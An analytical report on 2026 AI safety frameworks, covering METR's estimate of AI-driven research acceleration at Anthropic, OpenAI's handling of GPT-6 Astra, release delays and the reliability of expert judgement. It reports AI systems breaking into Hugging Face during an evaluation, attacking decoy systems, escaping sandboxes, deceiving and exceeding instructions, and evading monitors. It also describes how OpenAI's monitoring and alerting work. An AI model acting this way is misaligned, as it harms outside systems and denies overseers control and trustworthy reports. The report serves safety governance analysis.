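A claim that progress has doubled depends on the normal pace it is compared with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside METR's review, uses the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of its evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's estimates as reported by Brinsa and by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as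 Fast* (2026).

| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, using other evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

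The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for uncertainty about which models to include or what to assume about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR thought most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well.

Anthropic's policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose. If this means the whole industry, the relevant figure is 1.4, well short of double. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later improvement look larger by comparison.

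The policy requires the normal pace to cover at least three generations of models but sets no minimum length for the faster period, and a single jump can look like a new trend over a short enough period. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 10. Progress seems to have doubled when measured over one year, but it is only 1.5 times the normal rate over two years, and the ratio keeps falling as the period gets longer.

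Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the models Anthropic has released could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. The speed-up estimates he lists rose quickly as Anthropic and METR added newer models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, gave at least 1.5, the one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's estimate was about 1.9. A lasting trend would produce this pattern, but estimates that change this quickly are a weak basis for deciding whether the speed-up is above or below 2.

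### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's policy seems to set a low bar for showing causation, since automation only has to be a *plausible* explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain.

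People inside the company did not agree either. One researcher told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives a third explanation, that some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort of any kind.

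With an 80% share, AI easily passes the plausibility test. But the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect *without* significant help from AI, which is harder to meet than a doubling of the old rate. Suppose progress is running at twice its old rate, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. The other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one, so actual progress is only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times, what it would have been without AI. With AI's share still at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice what it would have been without AI.

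| Progress now, as a multiple of the old rate | AI's share of the increase | Multiple of the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.1 |

This calculation is rough because it assumes that the effects add up. If they multiply or depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, a new colleague who does most of their work with Claude is both a hire and an instance of automation. But the calculation shows how much the answer depends on which comparison is used. Cotra compared METR's figures with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who gave equal weight to the comparison with a world without AI could accept all of METR's central estimates and conclude that it had not.

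### Observing and expecting

Anthropic can meet the threshold if it *expects* progress to double, even before it observes a doubling. This makes sense for a company that needs time to build safeguards. By the time a new model's scores show a faster trend, the research behind that model is months old, and Anthropic's filing described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

The policy does not specify how soon the doubling has to come or how likely it has to be. A company that expected AI to double the pace of research within ten years could have declared the threshold crossed in 2023, while one that looked only three months ahead might still not have declared it. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts that METR saw. The determination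 may well be right, but outsiders cannot later check it against what happened, because it contains no prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

The policy requires a second forecast, that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Davidson describes this acceleration as a loop in which more capable models provide more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gains are large enough at every step.

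He thinks better models have added much more labour than he expected. He is less sure how much that labour will speed up research, because researchers with plenty of AI assistance may run out of computing power for their experiments, and extra labour would then achieve little. The pace of progress has already roughly doubled without such a shortage, which counts against the view that compute is a tight limit, but the limit could still take effect later. METR reported no bottleneck that it expected to stop the acceleration. Cotra goes furthest, arguing that if the gains compound, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

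Anyone who argues that progress must slow down soon therefore needs to identify what will slow it, and METR did not find a candidate. The lack of a candidate favours Anthropic's forecast, at least over the next few model generations. It is a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to continue for long, because the evidence so far is strongest on tasks that people can specify clearly and grade, and much of research is deciding which tasks are worth doing.

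### A model or a trend

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern a particular model. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, the company knows which model to protect. The acceleration route concerns how fast a series of models improves, which is not a property of any one model. The size of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 doesn't by itself show how fast the series is improving.

This matters in practice because several of Anthropic's obligations are tied to individual models. Its policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must obtain an external review of the report. After November 10, Anthropic had met the threshold but had not identified a model that crossed it, and it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. If none does, the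 review requirement has not yet taken effect.

A different commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, *or will imminently develop*, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then have to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it could do so. The determination about future models may well satisfy the first condition. The second is much harder to satisfy, because Anthropic cannot see its competitors' unreleased models.

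Anthropic could resolve most of this by assessing both and saying which obligations follow from each. It could treat every model it uses for research as highly capable once the trend crosses the threshold, or name the first model it expects to qualify. Either option would be stricter than leaving the matter open and would not require better measurements.

### What followed from the determination

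Meeting the threshold had little immediate effect. Anthropic did not have to stop training or withdraw a model. It wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last.

The policy does list what Anthropic plans to do about models of this kind:

- fund ambitious "moonshot" research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
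- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programme, which it had already done by October;
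- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one external reviewer.

These plans do not include Anthropic's stronger recommendations for the whole industry, under which even a developer's chief executive should be unable to cause a catastrophe with its models.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

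The largest change came on November 30, when Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A threshold for runaway research ought to lead to something close to this. But version 3.4 did not require any of it unless Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead over its rivals, and Amodei listed the company's measures as voluntary. Anthropic can therefore end the pause when it chooses, without first showing that it meets a standard.

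The case also bears on Karnofsky's argument that a heavy penalty discourages honest findings. Anthropic declared this threshold crossed on incomplete evidence, days before its shares began trading, when it could have kept calling the question uncertain. It might not have done so if the declaration had required it to stop. But a declaration with few consequences is also easier to make, and this one mainly told investors and governments that Anthropic was worried. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current.

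## Release decisions made by threshold and by judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or cancelled several models in 2026. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached a threshold in the company's framework. In the other cases, staff decided that a model or its safeguards were not good enough, although no published threshold clearly required them to hold the model back.

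### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, but the framework's text is less clear. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level, the model needs extra safeguards during development. In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

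Whether that was enough depends on what "specified" means. If a list of controls counts, OpenAI had met the condition by the day of its announcement. If the framework requires a written standard like the one for the High level, OpenAI had none, and a determination that Astra was Critical should have stopped all work on the model until OpenAI wrote one. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. The version still in force says that the company has no Critical models.

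OpenAI therefore worked out most of the requirements while the model's release was pending. It isolated model-written code from the rest of its systems, cut risky workloads off from the internet, and began using its own models to attack these barriers continuously.

OpenAI also set up a monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking something up. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This if-then rule puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, although an agent could do a lot of damage in the hour this can take. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the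 models.

### The evidence for Astra's release

On September 1, OpenAI published its reasons for deciding that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

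Experts then tested the model on well-defended software. It built an attack that escaped from a browser and ran commands on the computer. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control.

OpenAI still had to interpret the threshold. The Critical level requires a model to find flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two systems are not "many", but OpenAI's staff applied it against the company's commercial interest.

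They also had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts to catch such people. The announcement gives Astra's refusal rate but not the rate it had to reach.

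OpenAI wrote a test for unauthorised actions based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that its agents had been running at the time, and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, went for the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer refused to approve an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

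The more tests a model passes without misbehaving, the more reassuring its record is. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that upper limit is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. This is a good reason to keep monitoring the model after release, as OpenAI does.

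OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after first announcing it. It initially gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

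### Why OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework

Both the threshold and OpenAI's response to the break-in delayed Astra. Immediately after the break-in, before OpenAI had any doubts about Astra's level, it paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the break-in, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. The two causes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework.

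Constantin reports that OpenAI believed most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building. The break-in exposed two gaps.

One was about timing. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and still being evaluated. The framework requires security controls during development, but it does not clearly require monitoring that would have caught a model misbehaving in an evaluation.

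The other gap was that OpenAI had misjudged which work was dangerous. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, so staff no longer have to predict which of those runs will go wrong.

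OpenAI has said the new framework will bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It is less clear how much of this will take the form of rules. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, says the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has published parts of its new approach separately. On September 28, it proposed safety cases for training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI in October, describes how the company moved training and evaluation offline and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were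 supposed to be isolated. By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

These posts are more informative than the old framework about what OpenAI does now. But they describe practices and early guidelines, often without making clear which ones OpenAI has committed to keeping.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

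OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back for directions.

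*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. This ability would have been one of its main attractions to customers, but it also made the fault more serious, because people who hand over a long task are less likely to notice when a model exceeds its instructions.

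No capability threshold explains the decision. Deception is not one of the three dangers for which OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical levels, but it is on a second list of dangers that OpenAI is still studying, as one way a model could undermine safeguards. If a model with High or Critical capabilities tends to behave this way, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at cyberattacks as Astra, so this requirement probably applied.

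The framework therefore made the model's deception relevant to its release but set no limit on how much was acceptable. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring compensated for the deception, as it had partly done when it released Astra despite evidence that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, but it decided not to. Jain described the model's behaviour but not the standard it had failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell or whether Astra would have passed the same tests comfortably.

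Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version was less aligned in at least some respects. Developers can sometimes skip a capability assessment when a new model is less capable than one they have already cleared, as Anthropic has done. They cannot skip an alignment assessment for the same reason, because alignment can get worse from one version to the next.

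OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra without announcing what would have made it acceptable. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an improved Astra. OpenAI also said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Anthropic's restrictions in April and November

In April, several months before OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the risk of cyberattacks. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work instead. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company had judged that the model was below the threshold for automated research.

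The two companies reached similar arrangements in different ways. Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra and restricted its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's restriction was tighter, even though OpenAI's was the one that resulted from a threshold.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because, Amodei wrote, its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones.

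The policy did not require the pause, and when Amodei announced it, he did not say how often the classifiers failed or what failure rate would be acceptable. A published standard would have been useful, because classifiers are easier to test than most of what the frameworks cover. For example, Anthropic could have stated how many hours skilled testers must search without finding a general way past the classifiers, and then reported the result.

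News reports differ on what the accompanying six-week delay applies to. Johnson describes it as a delay to the latest model's release, while Ortutay describes it as a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. If the six weeks began with the announcement and Anthropic doesn't extend them, the delay would end on January 11, 2027. The pause on general releases has no end date and depends on the classifiers reaching Anthropic's standard.

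Amodei makes a much larger promise in the same essay. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition in this if-then commitment is the company's own belief, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell when it had been met.

The table compares the four delays.

| Delay | What prompted it | Whether the framework required it | What the company published | What would end it |
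|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses from July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Not clearly | Descriptions of its new controls | Meeting the new security requirements. The largest run restarted on August 28 |
| Astra, August | Tests and expert assessments that could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, but the framework left unclear how much work had to stop | The threshold, results on capabilities and safeguards, and a system card | A judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |
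| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and unauthorised behaviour in alignment tests | Probably required safeguards that held up against the behaviour, but set no limit on it | A short explanation to the press | Nothing announced. OpenAI cancelled the model |
| Anthropic's general releases, November | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | No | The reason, without the standard | A judgement that the classifiers are good enough |

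OpenAI released Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and it published far more about Astra. This is partly because companies publish system cards for models they release, but the threshold also required OpenAI to answer a specific question in public. The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was more cautious but much harder to check.

### What a stricter rule would have stopped

Critics of holistic assessment worry that it lets companies release models that a rule would have stopped. The release of Astra gives this concern some support. OpenAI confirmed that the model was at its highest danger level and released it two days later. The framework allowed this because it requires only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

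Several plausible rules would have stopped or delayed Astra's release. A ban on releasing Critical models would have stopped it. If OpenAI had promised to update its framework before releasing such a model, rather than saying it expected to, Astra would probably still have been unreleased three months later. A requirement that the model refuse 95% of the requests in the jailbreak tests would also have delayed the release, but a 90% requirement would not have.

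But stopping Astra would not necessarily have made OpenAI's customers safer. They would have kept using Sol, which refused fewer harmful requests and behaved worse in the tests of unauthorised actions. Sol was also less capable, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered less. Judgement has the advantage of letting a developer weigh these considerations against each other, which a rule based only on the new model does not allow.

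In the other cases, by contrast, people held a model back even though their rules allowed them to release it. A company that followed only the capability thresholds could have released Mythos Preview to everyone, and Anthropic could have continued its general releases in November. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the thresholds would probably have required strong safeguards but not cancellation.

This does not mean that judgement is generally stricter. A threshold sets a minimum level of caution, so OpenAI and Anthropic could hold these models back under their existing frameworks. Critics object to replacing that minimum with judgement, and cases in which a company did more than the minimum are weak evidence of what it would do without one.

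### Dangers without a threshold

Defenders of judgement can also claim that it catches dangers no threshold covers. Mythos Preview is the clearest example, because people who saw what the model could do did not need a cyberattack threshold to decide that a general release was a bad idea.

The claim fits the other cases less well. OpenAI's framework named deception as a danger, and every company's framework covers misuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic lacked a standard for how much deception is acceptable or how good a classifier has to be. Their staff supplied one after seeing the model. That is useful, though the companies could write down such standards before the next model.

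The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim. OpenAI's staff had discretion to monitor whatever they thought was dangerous, but they did not monitor the run that went wrong. They responded sensibly afterwards, but the agents had already compromised another company's systems. A rule to monitor every test in which a capable model uses tools, though cruder, would probably have worked better. According to OpenAI's retrospective tests, the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in.

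In both Astra cases, tests had already shown the problem. The same people may be good at judging a danger once they have evidence of it but much worse at guessing where the next one will come from.

### Models that nobody held back

In all of these cases, a company stopped or slowed something. A release that should have been stopped usually looks like any other release, at least until something goes wrong.

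Suppose two companies each hold back two dangerous models in a year. The first had four dangerous models, so it caught half of them, while the second had twenty and caught a tenth. Their public records of delays would be identical. To compare the companies, one would need to know how many dangerous models each had released, which neither company would know.

Some mistakes are eventually discovered. OpenAI released Sol before it wrote the decoy test that Sol failed 56% of the time, so the people who approved the release did not have that result. OpenAI wrote the test only because other agents had broken into a real company. The release was not necessarily wrong, since Sol's safeguards may well have prevented any harm. The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was also discovered only later.

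Delaying a release can also be a mistake. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused no serious harm if OpenAI had released it with good monitoring. Customers never used it, so no one can judge from their experience whether OpenAI was right to cancel it.

The record of delays is probably incomplete. Anthropic announced its November pause in an essay that also proposed new laws, and it had an obvious reason to publicise its restraint. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Companies may have quietly abandoned other models, and staff may have wanted to stop others but been unable to.

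## How reliable expert judgement is

Researchers have tested expert judgement in fields where the right answer eventually becomes known, and some have tested how well people judge AI. But nobody can count how often AI companies have misjudged a dangerous model.

### Experts against formulas

Researchers have compared two ways of drawing a conclusion from the same evidence since the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl took up the question. Grove and Meehl (1996) call them clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people think about the evidence informally and sometimes discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, they apply a fixed procedure, such as an equation. A safety committee that weighs everything it has read about a model is using the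 clinical method.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the difference was small or the experts did better.

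This result gives only limited support to capability thresholds. Someone who builds a formula to predict which patients will relapse can check it against many patients who did or didn't. Nobody has fitted a capability threshold to a record of catastrophes, so a threshold is mostly a judgement that experts made earlier. The result does count against the idea that experienced people can always weigh mixed evidence better than a procedure can. Even without past outcomes to check it against, a fixed procedure has the advantage of giving the same answer whenever the evidence is the same.

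### Scatter between experts

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a financial services firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices. Staff at both were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the offices returned very different quotes.

Kahneman calls this kind of scatter noise, as distinct from bias. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he and his co-writers illustrate the difference with people's guesses about how long a kitchen renovation will take. If the guesses are too short on average, that average error is the bias. The spread among the guesses is the noise.

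Experts' judgements of the same case can vary much more than managers expect. Insurance Thought Leadership describes a 2015 study in which Kahneman gave cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports an insurance audit in which two underwriters pricing the same policy typically differed by 55%, and two adjusters settling the same claim by 43%. A 55% difference means that if two quotes average $10,000, one is $7,250 and the other $12,750. When Kahneman and his colleagues asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

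This research is unusually easy to apply to AI, because measuring noise does not require knowing the right answer. A company could give the same test results to two groups of staff who don't talk to each other, and ask each whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the groups disagree, the real decision probably depended on who was on the committee.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 study in AI safety testing, three experts rated a model's answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes, and they agreed less than they would have by chance on whether the model had kept to appropriate boundaries.

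These experts' ratings differed because they held different principles about what an AI system should do for someone in distress, not just because they were inconsistent. Averaging the ratings would have hidden that. A company whose experts disagree in this way has to choose a standard itself, even if it consults more experts.

### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method in the late 1980s for finding out which experts to trust. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works:

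1. Analysts write calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do, or soon will.
2. For each calibration question, and for each question the study is really about, every expert gives a median estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
3. The analysts compare the ranges with the true answers. An expert with ten questions should expect one answer to fall outside the range. The chance of three or more falling outside through bad luck alone is 7%, and the chance of five or more is 0.2%. These probabilities serve as scores for accuracy.
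4. The analysts also score how narrow the ranges are, and multiply the two scores. Accuracy scores vary much more between experts, so a confident expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.
5. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analysts combine the other experts' answers in proportion to their scores.

One study used this method to estimate the damage done by invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about figures the government had not yet published, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Giving all nine equal weight produced a combined score of 0.044, while Cooke's method gave weight to only two experts and scored 0.928. Both weightings produced similar median estimates of the damage,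 but the ranges were 34% wider on average with equal weights.

Most experts do badly on these tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, though most of the studies had at least one who did.

It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by their scores improves predictions. Colson and Cooke point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a true test is rarely possible, since people consult experts about things they can't observe. Researchers instead set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the others. In these tests, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

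The weighted answers did better overall because their ranges were narrower, but they were slightly less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A company mainly worried about missing a danger might prefer the wider ranges. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, the weight given to each of seven experts ranged from all to none, depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke also helped write these evaluations of his own method, and other researchers have questioned whether it is better than equal weighting.

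Experts are bad at identifying the best judges among their colleagues, which may be the finding that matters most for AI companies. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. A company that gives the most weight to its senior researchers may therefore not be relying on its best judges.

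### Calibration questions for AI risk

Calibration questions have to be close to the questions that matter. General knowledge won't do, because experts are no better at it than other people, and their scores on it don't predict how well they judge their own field. For AI risk, a company might ask:

- what the next model will score on a dangerous-capability test that nobody has run yet;
- how many hours skilled testers will need to find a general way past a new misuse classifier;
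- what share of novices will complete each step of a laboratory trial;
- how many serious alerts the monitoring system will produce in a month of internal use;
- how many of twenty week-long research tasks a model will finish without help.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how informative such questions could be. The researchers assumed when planning it that 40.4% of the people with AI models would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Their assumption was not a careful forecast, but a biologist who had been 90% sure that the result would be between 25% and 55% would have learned something about their own judgement.

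*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a single anomaly affecting many questions can give even a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. If all ten questions concern one model's test scores and the model turns out to be surprisingly capable, the expert may miss all ten for the same reason. It would be better to spread the questions over several models, dangers and months.

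A more serious problem is that a catastrophe depends on many things a test score doesn't measure. According to Colson and Cooke, expert judgement suits questions that measurement could answer in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Whether a model would enable a novice to make a pathogen is a question of this kind. But predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour, as seems to be the case for how many groups will try to make a weapon in the next five years. Cooke's method would therefore be more useful for judging capabilities and safeguards than for estimating the probability of an attack.

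Relying on expert judgement would be expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the relevant dangers, and that checking their estimates against the truth is still an unsolved problem.

AI forecasters might reduce the cost. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. How well they do on unusual ones is less clear, including conditional forecasts (e.g. "If we release this model, how much will the chance of an attack rise?").

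Choosing good forecasters matters for AI systems too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of the ten best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known experiment on how well people judge AI's usefulness is a randomised trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

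| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39% longer) |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. The outside experts knew the details of the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were even further from the result than the developers' estimates.

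The developers' experience during the study hardly corrected their expectations, possibly because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Anthropic's staff face the same difficulty when they estimate how much a model has multiplied their productivity.

The trial was small and covered experienced people working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not apply to other settings or later models. METR began a second study in August 2025 that eventually included 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers returning from the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (95% interval 15% less to 9% more).

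METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR believes that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in its first trial, but it could not say how much more. The slowdown found in the first trial is therefore out of date, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own gains from AI.

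Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

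METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers as well as the people using the tools.

If a company's researchers overestimate how much a model helps them, they will tend to think it is closer to a threshold for automated research than it is. That error leads to more caution, but when people forecast AI progress, they make the opposite error and underestimate it.

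### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more optimistic about its progress than most forecasters, included his own predictions.

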